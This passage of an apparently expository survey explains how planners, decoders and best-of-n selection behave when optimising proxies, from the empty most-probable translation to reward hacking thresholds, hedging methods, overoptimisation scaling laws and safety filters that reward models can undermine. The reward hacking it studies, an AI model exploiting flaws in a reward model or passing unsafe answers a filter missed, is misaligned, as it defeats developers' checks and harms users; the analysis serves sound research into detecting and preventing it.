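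*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) gives each of the two uses its own discount factor. The evaluation factor is part of the problem and determines how good a plan is. The planner uses a guidance factor, which may be lower. If the planner has a perfect model of its surroundings and can complete its calculations, a lower guidance factor can save computation but cannot produce a better plan. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) analyses how much worse the plan can be in that case, which depends on the problem's rewards and on how actions change the situation.

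### When a shorter horizon gives better plans

Planners usually have to estimate their model from data. If an agent has tried an action only three times and happened to get a good result each time, the model will predict a good result with certainty. A planner that looks many steps ahead can then make an elaborate plan that depends on this coincidence. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a learning algorithm with too many rules to choose from picks one that fits the quirks of its training data.

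The paper shows that the guidance factor, γ, controls how many policies the planner can choose from, where a policy assigns an action to every state. For fixed rewards without ties, only one policy can be optimal at γ = 0, the one that always takes the largest immediate reward. As γ rises, more policies become optimal for some possible model of the world, and none drop out. With S states and A actions, the number reaches at least A^(S−2) under a mild condition on the rewards. For 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

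This leads to a limit on the value lost by planning with an estimated model. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ R(γₑ − γ) / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2SAΠ/δ) / (2n)],

where R is the largest possible reward, γₑ is the evaluation factor, γ is the guidance factor, Π is the number of policies that can be optimal at γ, and n is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state. The first term is the cost of caring too little about the future, and it disappears when γ = γₑ. The second is the cost of trusting a poor model, which grows with γ and shrinks as data accumulate. The best compromise is usually a γ below γₑ that rises with the amount of data.

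The formula explains the direction of the effect but is far too loose to use for choosing γ. With 10 states, 2 actions, 20 observations of each state-action pair, γₑ = 0.99, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, its upper bound on the loss is more than 170R, although the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100R.

The experiments are more convincing. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, set the evaluation factor to 0.99, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour to learn from. On average, the best guidance factor was well below 0.99 for every amount of data and rose as the data increased. The planner came close to the best factor each time by testing candidates on data it had held back.

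In those experiments the planner lacked data but had enough computing power to solve each estimated problem exactly. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave the planner an accurate simulator for RockSample, a standard test problem with far too many states to solve exactly. The planner chose each action by simulating possible futures, and they varied the number of simulations (5,000, 20,000 or 100,000) and the maximum number of steps in each. For every number of simulations, an intermediate length earned the most reward, and the best length increased with the number of simulations. Longer simulations spread the same effort over many more possible futures, so the planner estimates each one less accurately. When computation is limited, pursuing a short-sighted proxy can therefore work better than pursuing the real objective, as well as being quicker.

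### When deeper search makes choices worse

Chess programs play better when they search deeper, but Nau proved that this isn't true for an infinite class of game trees. In these games, as the search gets deeper, the program's choices become no better than random, unless the search reaches the end of the game. Researchers had long assumed that deeper search improved play in general.

The simplest of these games has two moves in every position. Whenever the choice matters, one move lets the player force a win and the other lets the opponent force one. Suppose that the evaluation function labels a position as "won" or "lost", is right 90 per cent of the time, and makes its errors independently. A program that looks one move ahead compares the two positions it could reach and picks the one with the better label, or picks at random if the labels are the same, so it chooses correctly 90 per cent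 of the time. Searching deeper lowers this to 86 per cent at depth 2, 77 per cent at depth 4 and 59 per cent at depth 8, and the figure continues to fall towards 50 per cent.

Deeper search fails here because minimax treats its estimates as exact. A single wrong label can change the value of a whole branch, and a deeper search includes many more labels. As the search deepens, both moves become more likely to receive the same value, so the program has to choose between them at random.

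Nau noted that this pathology did not appear to occur in chess or checkers. Real games differ from his trees in several ways. In chess, for instance, a position that is good for one side usually leads to others that are good for that side, so the errors and values of neighbouring positions are related. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) shows that the pathology disappears in a model with real-valued scores and a suitable description of the evaluation error.

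Looking further ahead can also lead to worse moves in actual games and puzzles. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) tested two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. They concluded that harmful look-ahead is more common than researchers had thought. A program may therefore play better overall with a deeper search but still choose worse moves in particular positions.

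### Searching for the most probable sentence

Language models also have to search a tree that is too large to explore. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it gives a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these gives the probability of a complete output:

P(y) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ given y₁) × P(y₃ given y₁ and y₂) × …,

where the last token is a marker that ends the text. In translation, each probability also depends on the original sentence. Developers want a good translation, and the proxy is the one with the highest probability.

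Finding the most probable translation is hard, even though scoring any single one is easy. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens, too many to score them all. Some language models have vocabularies of about 256,000 tokens, according to *Uncertainty-Guided Likelihood Tree Search* (2024). Yining Chen and colleagues proved in 2018 that finding the most probable output of a recurrent neural network, an older type of language model, is NP-hard.

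The simplest shortcut is greedy search, which takes the most probable token at each step. It can miss a more probable sequence that starts with a less likely token. Suppose the first token is "The" with probability 0.6 or "A" with probability 0.4. The best continuation after "The" has probability 0.3, so the pair has probability 0.18. The best continuation after "A" has probability 0.9, so that pair has probability 0.36. Greedy search picks "The" and never finds the more probable pair.

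Beam search keeps several partial outputs instead of one. At each step, it extends each of them by every possible token and keeps the k most probable results, where k is the beam width. A width of 2 is enough to find the better pair in this example. To produce 20 tokens with a width of 10, the network processes about 200 partial sentences instead of 10⁹⁰. Beam search isn't guaranteed to find the most probable output, but wider beams usually come closer to it. One would therefore expect them to produce better translations, until they take too long.

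### The empty translation

*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a search method that is guaranteed to find a model's most probable translation. Every added token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a partial translation can only become less probable as it grows. The search starts with the probability of the translation that beam search found. It then explores one branch at a time and abandons a branch once its probability falls below that of the best complete translation so far. It always tries the end marker first, so it often finds a complete translation with a high probability early and can discard more branches. The method is too slow for practical use.

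They applied it to all 2,169 sentences of the WMT15 English–German test set, a standard collection of news text, using a Transformer model. They measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on the short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Failed to find most probable translation | Empty translations |
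|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search scored well largely because it failed to find these empty translations. Even with a beam width of 100, which took ten times as long as a width of 10, it missed the most probable translation for 53.6 per cent of sentences. But its BLEU score declined at large widths because its translations became too short.

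If BLEU stands in for the intended objective, U, and the model's probability is the proxy, the search shortfall for a beam of width 10 is 2.1 − 30.3 = −28.2. The search errors therefore raised the BLEU score by 28.2 points. BLEU is a crude measure of quality, since a good translation may use different words from the human one, but no reasonable measure would favour an empty translation. The model's probability was a very poor proxy, and the incomplete search made this hard to see. Some searching still helped, as beam search at width 10 scored a point higher than greedy search.

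Other models had the same problem. The best system that Stahlberg and Byrne tested, a larger Transformer, reached a BLEU score of 31.7 with beam search, yet its most probable translation was empty for 25.8 per cent of sentences. The rates for two models with other designs were 41.2 and 47.7 per cent. The problem was worst for long sentences. With the original model, the most probable translation was empty for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens.

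Banning very short outputs didn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required each translation to be more than a quarter as long as the original sentence, many were still only 30 to 50 per cent as long. The model was biased towards short translations in general, and the empty translation was the extreme case.

A common remedy is length normalisation, which divides the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens. This makes exact search slower, and it was feasible on only about half of the test set. On those sentences, exact search scored 27.2 without normalisation and 36.4 with it, while beam search at width 10 scored 37.0 without and 36.3 with. Changing the proxy therefore removed exact search's 9.8-point deficit. But exact search with the normalised proxy still scored slightly lower than beam search with the original one, and Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that normalisation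 corrects the length of translations without fixing the underlying fault in the model.

### Why the most probable text can be a bad one

A good translation can be improbable because there are so many alternatives. If a good translation has 20 tokens, including the end marker, and the model gives each a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. If the model gives a probability of 0.001 to ending the text immediately, the empty translation is more probable than the good one, even though the model assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to the translation not being empty. A good translation of 10 tokens would have a probability of 0.028, well above that of the empty one. A narrow beam avoids returning the empty translation because it discards the end marker at the first step, when many other tokens are more likely. A wide beam may keep it, and the empty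 translation then becomes the most probable candidate as the others grow longer and their probabilities fall.

The most probable sequence can also be very different from a typical one. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but its probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, and 100 flips nearly always produce roughly 70 heads.

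Stahlberg and Byrne treat empty translations as an error of the model. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a perfectly trained model could produce them if its training data contained a few bad examples. Suppose a short sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a share ε of the training examples is split evenly among 10 bad outputs. Each good translation has a probability of (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output ε/10, so a good translation remains the most probable as long as ε is below one third. A scientific paper, however, might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts. A bad output then becomes the most probable if ε is more than about 8 × 10⁻³⁰, which is far less than one example in a trillion.

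Sampling, which picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, would produce such a bad output only once in a trillion attempts. But it is vulnerable to another kind of noise. If one in ten words in the training stories is misspelled, a sampled story of 100 words will have about ten misspellings, while the most probable story has none. The chance that a sampled story has no misspellings is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. (Yoshida and colleagues mistakenly give 10⁻¹⁰⁰.) Whether a fuller search helps therefore depends on the kind of error in the model.

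### The objective that beam search optimises

Beam search is a poor way to find the most probable text, but one can also describe it as a perfect way to optimise something else. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, worked out what that would be. They start from surprisal, u = −ln P, which is high for an unlikely token and zero for a certain one. The most probable text has the lowest total surprisal. They then subtract a penalty from the usual objective:

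ln P(y) − λ × Σ(uₜ − mₜ)²,

where uₜ is the surprisal of the token at step t, mₜ is the lowest surprisal available at that step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. As λ grows without limit, any departure from the most probable next token becomes unacceptable, and the best output is exactly the one that greedy search finds. A similar formula for sets of k partial outputs gives beam search.

Without the penalty, the empty translation scores better than the 20-token one. Its total surprisal is 6.91, all from one very unlikely token, compared with 20 × 0.357 = 7.13 for the 20-token translation. At the first step, the empty translation's surprisal is 6.55 above the minimum, so its penalty is 6.55²λ = 42.9λ. The 20-token translation has no penalty if it uses the most probable token at every step, so it scores better for any λ above about 0.005.

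Meister and colleagues connect this to a hypothesis in cognitive science that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. In "How big is the family that you cook for?", the word "that" is optional, but it marks the start of a new clause. Without it, "you" would have to both mark the clause and convey its own meaning. Beam search rarely chooses an output containing a very surprising token, so surprisal tends to be even across its outputs' tokens.

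The limiting case alone is no more useful than the bottle cap's objective. The description becomes informative if the objective also works without the procedure, and Meister and colleagues tested this by giving the penalised objective to an exact search. It performed about as well as beam search on standard translation tests. Penalties that favour even surprisal also reduced the damage from wide beams. Evenness correlated strongly with BLEU in their translation experiments, though this may be partly because the penalty rules out text that ends too early.

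The designers had written down one objective, the probability of the whole text. The incomplete search added a preference that nobody had written down, and by luck the objective the program actually pursued was better than the designers' own.

### The most probable output of current models

The most recent published exact searches appear to be those of Yoshida and colleagues, who examined models from 2023 and earlier. For LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the most probable response was empty for 70.7 per cent of 1,000 prompts. The figure was 16 per cent for Alpaca and 7.7 per cent for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA-7B trained further on complete answers to users. But some of their non-empty most probable responses were also useless. Alpaca's was a placeholder for "no output" on 46 prompts, and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt. The prompts with empty responses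 were generally open-ended, as one would expect if the problem comes from having many good answers.

Newer models might do better for the same reason that Alpaca and Guanaco did. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reports that language models put most of their probability on a small share of possible continuations, and that this share shrinks after alignment, the further training that makes them follow instructions and preferences. With fewer likely alternatives, each good answer has a higher probability and is less likely to rank below a bad one.

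Evidence suggests that a more probable answer is not reliably a better one. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) tested eight methods of generating text on six benchmarks, using Qwen and Olmo models with up to 8 billion parameters. Across different questions, more probable answers were usually more likely to be correct, especially in mathematics. Among 32 answers to the same question, the correlation between probability and correctness was zero on average, and mathematics was the only exception. One likely explanation is that easy questions tend to have answers that are both probable and correct. Probability therefore helps predict which questions a model will get right, but a search only chooses among answers to the same question.

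Zenn and Geiping also found that changing a method's settings almost always made the outputs more probable, but lowered accuracy about as often as it raised it. They used beam widths of only 1 to 3, with length normalisation, so their results cover moderate increases in probability and do not show what an exact search would return.

Translation systems still commonly use beam search, with widths of about 4 to 10 in production, according to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026). *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) finds that probability and quality are only weakly related above a certain probability. Wider beams can also reduce quality when the score includes more than probability. In *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025), which adjusts token scores to favour the effects of alignment training, quality fell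 rapidly as the beam widened. Applying the adjustment only at steps where the model was uncertain made wider beams useful.

*Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT* (2026) describes a translation system for an indigenous language of Mexico that sometimes stopped in the middle of a word. The model gave the complete word a higher score, but a beam search of width 4 could discard it before reaching the end. Increasing the width to 8 removed the fault in all the short phrases that the developers used to check for it. More computation was the right remedy here because the search was missing output that the model already scored higher.

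For long answers, the most probable output of a current model may well still be a bad one. If each token of a good 1,000-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. For that answer to rank first, the model would have to give an even smaller probability to the empty answer and to every refusal, stock phrase or copy of the prompt. Users would seldom notice the problem, because most language models generate text by sampling, which would almost never produce such an output. It would matter to a developer who replaced sampling with a more thorough search, hoping for better answers.

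## Choosing among candidate answers with a cheap score

A developer can sample several answers and use a reward model to pick one, instead of searching for the most probable answer. Sampling more answers often leads to a better choice, but it also makes the sample more likely to include an answer that the reward model scores far too high.

### Best-of-n and the distribution it approximates

The usual method is best-of-n. A language model generates n answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores each of them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. The language model's parameters stay the same, and it can generate the answers in parallel.

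Best-of-n involves two substitutions. The first is the reward model's score, r, which replaces the true value of an answer. The second replaces an ideal probability distribution that nobody can compute. Because reward models are least reliable on unusual answers, developers want high scores without moving too far from what the language model would normally write. One way to express this is to maximise

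(average of r) − (1/λ) × D(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the language model's original distribution over answers and π is the new one. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new distribution departs from the original. A larger λ permits a greater departure. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its score:

π*(x) = π_ref(x) × e^(λr(x)) / Z,

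where Z is the sum of π_ref(x) × e^(λr(x)) over all possible answers. Suppose there are only three, with original probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 per cent and scores of 0, 1 and 2. With λ = 1, their new probabilities are 40, 39 and 21 per cent. With λ = 3, they are 3, 19 and 78 per cent.

For a real language model, Z has far too many terms to add up. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, point out that drawing even one token from π* requires a sum over every possible continuation of the text. Best-of-n needs only n samples from the original distribution, and the KL divergence of its output from that distribution is at most ln n − 1 + 1/n. This bound is 1.40 for 10 answers, 3.62 for 100 and 5.91 for 1,000, so each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 to it.

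### Goodhart's law and the winner's curse

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers rely on it for control. Goodhart's law is now a general warning about turning measures into targets. It doesn't specify how far a measure can be optimized before it fails, or whether it must fail at all.

In 1971, petroleum engineers described the winner's curse in auctions for drilling rights. If every company estimates the value of an oil field with some error, the highest bid probably comes from a company that overestimated it. Best-of-n likewise picks the answer with the highest score, so that score usually overstates the answer's value.

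Choosing the highest-scoring answer can still yield a better answer, even when its score overstates its true value. Suppose that an answer's score is its true value plus an error, and that the two are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of n scores is on average √2 × m_n, where m_n is the average maximum of n standard normal draws. Value and error contribute equally to the score, so the winner's true value is on average half of this, or m_n/√2. This average rises with n, although the winner's score is on average twice its true value.

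Now suppose that one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that makes it worth −5 but always gives it the top score. The chance that at least one of n answers has the flaw is 1 − 0.999^n, which is about 1 per cent for 10 answers, 10 per cent for 100 and 63 per cent for 1,000.

| n | m_n | Average value of chosen answer, no flaw | Average value with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.13 |
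| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | −2.3 |

With the flaw, the average value peaks at about 1.27 with around 40 answers, and above about 350 answers the method does worse than picking one at random. A complete search would always return a flawed answer, worth −5. Stopping at 40 therefore gives a search shortfall of about −6.27, which means the short search does much better than the complete one.

An ordinary test of the reward model would hardly reveal this problem. The flaw lowers the share of random pairs of answers that the model ranks correctly only from 75 to 74.9 per cent, because few pairs contain a flawed answer. The decline therefore depends on how the errors are distributed, and in particular on which answers get the highest scores.

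### How the shape of the errors matters

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens with several kinds of error. Its main results assume that true values have upper and lower limits and that errors are independent of those values.

Suppose half of all answers are good, with a value of 1, and half are bad, with a value of 0. A score of 10 then comes from either a good answer with an error of 9 or a bad answer with an error of 10. If errors follow a standard normal distribution, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times less likely than an error of 9, so the answer is almost certainly good. If they follow a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1, which has fatter tails, an error of 10 is only 2.7 times less likely than an error of 9, and the ratio is the same for larger errors one unit apart. Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has much fatter tails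 still. Under it, an error of 10 is only 1.5 times less likely than an error of 9, and an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99.

| Score | Chance that the answer is good, normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

The winning score rises as n grows. With normal errors, best-of-n keeps improving towards the highest possible value, while with Laplace errors it levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, such as Student's t, it eventually does no better than a random choice, because an extreme score is almost no evidence of the answer's quality.

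Normally distributed errors can still be harmful if they are larger for bad answers than for good ones. Suppose their standard deviation is 2 for bad answers and 1 for good ones. An answer that scores 2 then has a 67 per cent chance of being good, but one that scores 4 has only a 14 per cent chance. Gui and colleagues prove that in such cases best-of-n can do worse than choosing at random. In one simulated case where performance declined, the proxy still had a ranking accuracy of 83 per cent.

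Fatter tails don't always cause a visible decline in performance. In simulations with up to 512 answers, Gui and colleagues found that performance declined for Student's t distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 answers, although theory predicts an eventual fall. A sample of 512 answers provides little information about the top 0.01 per cent of scores, so no test can guarantee that performance will keep improving beyond the number of answers tested.

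The results for real reward models are more reassuring. Gui and colleagues compared 13 reward models on published answers from four language models, covering five kinds of task with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, the top eighth of answers by score were better than average. The six exceptions were all in code generation. With Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked with two candidate answers and was 5.9 percentage points lower with 32. With three other reward models, any selection did harm, and correctness fell by 7.6 to 17.1 points. One of these three was Nemotron-340B, a very large model, so size alone does not prevent the problem.

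Gui and colleagues then used half of the data to set a limit on n for each combination and the other half to test it. The limits raised correctness by 9.2 points on average in the six bad cases, but by less than one point across all 65. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as their measure of the top scores at predicting where limits would help. So cases like my artificial example above, where ranking accuracy barely changed, may be less common in practice.

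### The hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues use the term "hacking threshold" for the point past which further selection lowers the true reward while the proxy reward and the KL divergence continue to rise. For best-of-n, the threshold is the number of answers sampled at that point.

In their simplest example, an answer that scores higher than a share x of all answers has a true reward proportional to x¹² × (1 − x). True reward therefore peaks at about the 92nd percentile of scores and falls to zero at the very top. On a scale where 1 is the highest possible true reward, the average is 0.19 for a single random answer, 0.68 for the highest-scoring of 12 or 13 answers, and 0.27 for the highest-scoring of 100.

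Their main theorem concerns the curve that shows how the true reward changes with the strength of selection. According to the theorem, this curve either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. This leaves four possibilities, which depend on whether true reward rises or falls with the proxy score among the lowest-scoring and the highest-scoring answers:

| Among the lowest scores | Among the highest scores | True reward under stronger selection |
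|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Improves steadily |
| Rises | Falls | Improves, then declines ("reward hacking") |
| Falls | Rises | Declines, then improves ("reward grokking") |
| Falls | Falls | Declines from the start |

Steady improvement is one of the four possibilities in the theorem that Khalaf and colleagues title "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", so the theorem doesn't show that a decline is inevitable.

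The theorem is also too broad as stated, because it covers any true reward with an upper and a lower limit. Suppose an answer is correct only if its score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1 per cent. The chance that best-of-n returns a correct answer is 40 per cent with one answer, 61 per cent with three, 5 per cent with 45 and 63 per cent with 1,000, so the curve turns twice. Gui and colleagues avoid this problem by proving that the curve for best-of-n has no more turning points than the curve of average true value against proxy rank. If the second curve has a single peak, a developer can safely stop at the first n where another answer no longer helps.

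### Hedging against the proxy

A developer who distrusts the highest scores can select less aggressively with soft best-of-n. This method also generates n answers, but picks one at random with a probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the answer's score. If three answers score 1, 2 and 3 and λ = 1, their chances are 9, 24 and 67 per cent. At λ = 0 all three are equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

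Khalaf and colleagues propose best-of-Poisson, which has one setting, μ, instead of the two in soft best-of-n, n and λ. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many answers and returns the one with the highest score. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they are after conversion to percentiles, its KL divergence is never more than 0.007 above that of the ideal distribution with the same average score. The second substitution in best-of-n is therefore easy to make almost harmless, but the first remains, because even an accurate approximation of the ideal distribution for a bad proxy favors answers that score well on that proxy.

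Their algorithm HedgeTune addresses the first substitution by choosing the strength of selection. It needs a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. The algorithm converts the proxy scores to percentiles, u, and for best-of-n it looks for the n at which

average of [true reward × (1/n + ln u)] = 0,

where the average is over the answers that best-of-n would choose. The left side is the rate at which the true reward changes with n, so it is zero at the top of the curve. It is also zero at the bottom of a dip, so a developer should check which of the two the algorithm has found.

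HedgeTune follows the pattern that Amodei and colleagues proposed for the cleaning robot, in which a few evaluations of the true objective are used to correct many evaluations of an easily computed proxy. The true scores might come from people or from a reward model that takes too much computation to run on every request. Developers need to collect these scores only once, as long as users' prompts still resemble those in the calibration set.

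Khalaf and colleagues first tested these methods on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, using a proxy that they deliberately reversed for the best answers. When the reversal affected only the top 5 per cent, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

In a more realistic test, they trained 44-million-parameter reward models to imitate the preferences of an established reward model, AlpacaRM, which stood in for the true reward. Each small model then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. The rise and fall was more pronounced when the researchers had reversed a random quarter of the training preferences, and when the models had less training data. Selecting answers with some proxies lowered the true reward from the start, so it was best to ignore those proxies. In a few runs the true reward fell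 or stayed level and then improved at large n. The test cannot show how well the answers would have satisfied people, because AlpacaRM is itself a proxy.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Hedging weakens selection for all answers alike. Another approach, called pessimism, lowers the scores of the answers that the reward model is most likely to misjudge. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this with a second, smaller network. They train it on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal activity. Its predictions should be accurate for familiar kinds of answer and poor for unusual ones, so the method subtracts the prediction error from the score:

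cautious score = r − λ × (prediction error).

Yu and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with answers from a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. With the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent when choosing among 512 answers. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6 per cent and was still 81.1 per cent at 512. They describe the improvement as steady, despite this small decline. Their reported gain of 15.5 per cent is relative and compares their method's peak with the reward model's result at 512. When both methods choose among 512 answers, the difference is 9.6 percentage points.

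The penalty requires two more network passes per answer, which together take about as much computation as scoring the answer with the reward model. This is usually small compared with what generating the answer takes.

The results on harder problems are more difficult to interpret:

| Test | Reward model alone, peak → 512 answers | Score with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
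| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On the two harder tests, the best method ignored the reward model's score and chose the most familiar answer. Some of the gain may come from answers in the right format rather than from better reasoning. The GSM8K prompt asked for the final number in a particular form, and Yu and colleagues found that the reward model often gave higher scores to long answers that ignored this instruction. The penalty lowered the scores of such answers because they looked unusual.

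In the paper's experiments, the networks with the lowest prediction error gave worse final accuracy than simpler ones, because they could also predict unusual answers accurately. With a strong penalty, the method would reject an excellent answer if it was unfamiliar.

Gui and colleagues found no clear decline on GSM8K with up to 256 answers, but Yu and colleagues found one with all three reward models they tried. The two experiments used different language models and reward models, so the decline seems to depend more on the combination of models than on the task.

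Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by win rate, the chance that the chosen answer beats another in a direct comparison. Earlier theory mostly used the average true reward, but people's comparisons show only which of two answers they prefer. Judged by win rate, ordinary best-of-n is still vulnerable to reward hacking, and they propose a variant that provably removes it. They also prove that earlier methods designed for average reward are not optimal for win rate.

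### Scaling laws for over-optimisation

In 2022, researchers at OpenAI tried to predict when selection would start to do harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as the true judge and trained smaller ones to imitate it. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the true reward by

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd),
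reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d),

where α describes how much selection helps at first and β how quickly the benefit fades. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β). The values of α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, so the researchers could predict the highest true reward for a model of a given size.

Small changes in β can greatly change the threshold. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or about 150 answers. If a better reward model halves β, the peak moves to d = 4, or about 24 million answers. A developer who samples a few hundred answers would see a decline with the first reward model and only improvement with the second.

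*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends these results to methods that train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well, with half the error of a quadratic formula in the KL divergence. Removing the separate reward model therefore doesn't remove over-optimisation.

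*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports how the highest true reward depends on the amount of training data. The researchers trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers. The highest true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data added slightly less than the one before. This formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so the experiment hardly distinguishes between them, but under both formulas the returns from more comparisons slowly diminish.

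### Tests and filters at runtime

A program can check some answers directly, by running code against tests or passing a formal proof to a proof checker. In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues had a language model attempt real software problems repeatedly. The share it solved at least once rose from 15.9 per cent with one attempt to 56 per cent with 250. But they identified the successes with the benchmark's own tests, which a developer with a new problem wouldn't have. On mathematics problems without an automatic check, the accuracy of answers chosen by majority voting or reward models stopped improving after a few hundred samples, even though the correct answer was usually among them.

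If a test sometimes accepts wrong answers, more attempts cannot raise accuracy above a certain limit. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and is wrong but passes the test with probability q. If a program keeps trying until an attempt passes, the result is correct with probability p/(p + q). With p = 10 per cent and q = 2 per cent, this is 83 per cent. On a harder problem with p = 1 per cent and the same q, it is 33 per cent. Extra attempts make it more likely that an answer passes, but not that a passing answer is correct. Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2024 that for this reason a weak model with many attempts may never match a single attempt by a stronger one.

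Developers can also combine a filter with a reward model, for example by rejecting answers that a safety model marks as dangerous and choosing the highest-scoring answer from the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) analyses how the two models' errors interact. If the safety model fails to reject some unsafe answers, the reward model's errors determine whether the program chooses one of them.

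Suppose that 2 per cent of answers are unsafe and the filter misses 5 per cent of those, so one answer in 1,000 is unsafe and gets through. If the reward model's scores don't depend on safety, the chosen answer is unsafe about 0.1 per cent of the time, however many candidates there are. If the reward model gives unsafe answers the highest scores, perhaps because they are more detailed, the figure is about 10 per cent with 100 candidates and 63 per cent with 1,000. A filter's error rate on ordinary answers is therefore not enough to predict how safe the whole system will be.

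### Scoring each step of the reasoning

A reward model can also score each step of a solution, in which case it is called a process reward model. Multiplying the step scores gives a score for the whole solution. If ten steps each have a 98 per cent chance of being correct, the solution scores 0.82. If one of them has only a 30 per cent chance, the score drops to 0.25. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used this approach to choose among 1,860 solutions to each of a set of competition mathematics problems. It chose a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for a reward model that judged only whole solutions.

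Step scores also let a program abandon a bad solution early, but they can greatly increase the pressure on the proxy. Suppose a program generates eight versions of each step, keeps the one with the highest score and continues from there. For a ten-step solution, the KL divergence can reach 10 × (ln 8 − 7/8), or about 12. Best-of-n would need about 460,000 complete solutions to reach the same figure, while the stepwise search generates only as much text as 8 complete solutions. The stepwise search could therefore pass the hacking threshold with much less computation.

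Results from 2025 suggest that step scores have weaknesses such a search could exploit. Gui and colleagues report that Udbhav Bamba and colleagues altered reasoning steps and found that fluent but corrupted steps could keep a high reward. Zhenru Zhang and colleagues found that language models often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so best-of-n tests that check only the final answer can favor process models that tolerate bad steps. Zhang's team also found that several process models gave their lowest score disproportionately often to the final answer, which suggests that the models had partly reverted to scoring outcomes instead of steps.

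### Models that grade their own answers

A language model can also score its own answers, which avoids training a separate reward model. But its scoring errors may coincide with its answering errors. If it misinterprets a question, it will probably give high scores to answers based on the same misinterpretation, and sampling more answers doesn't fix this.

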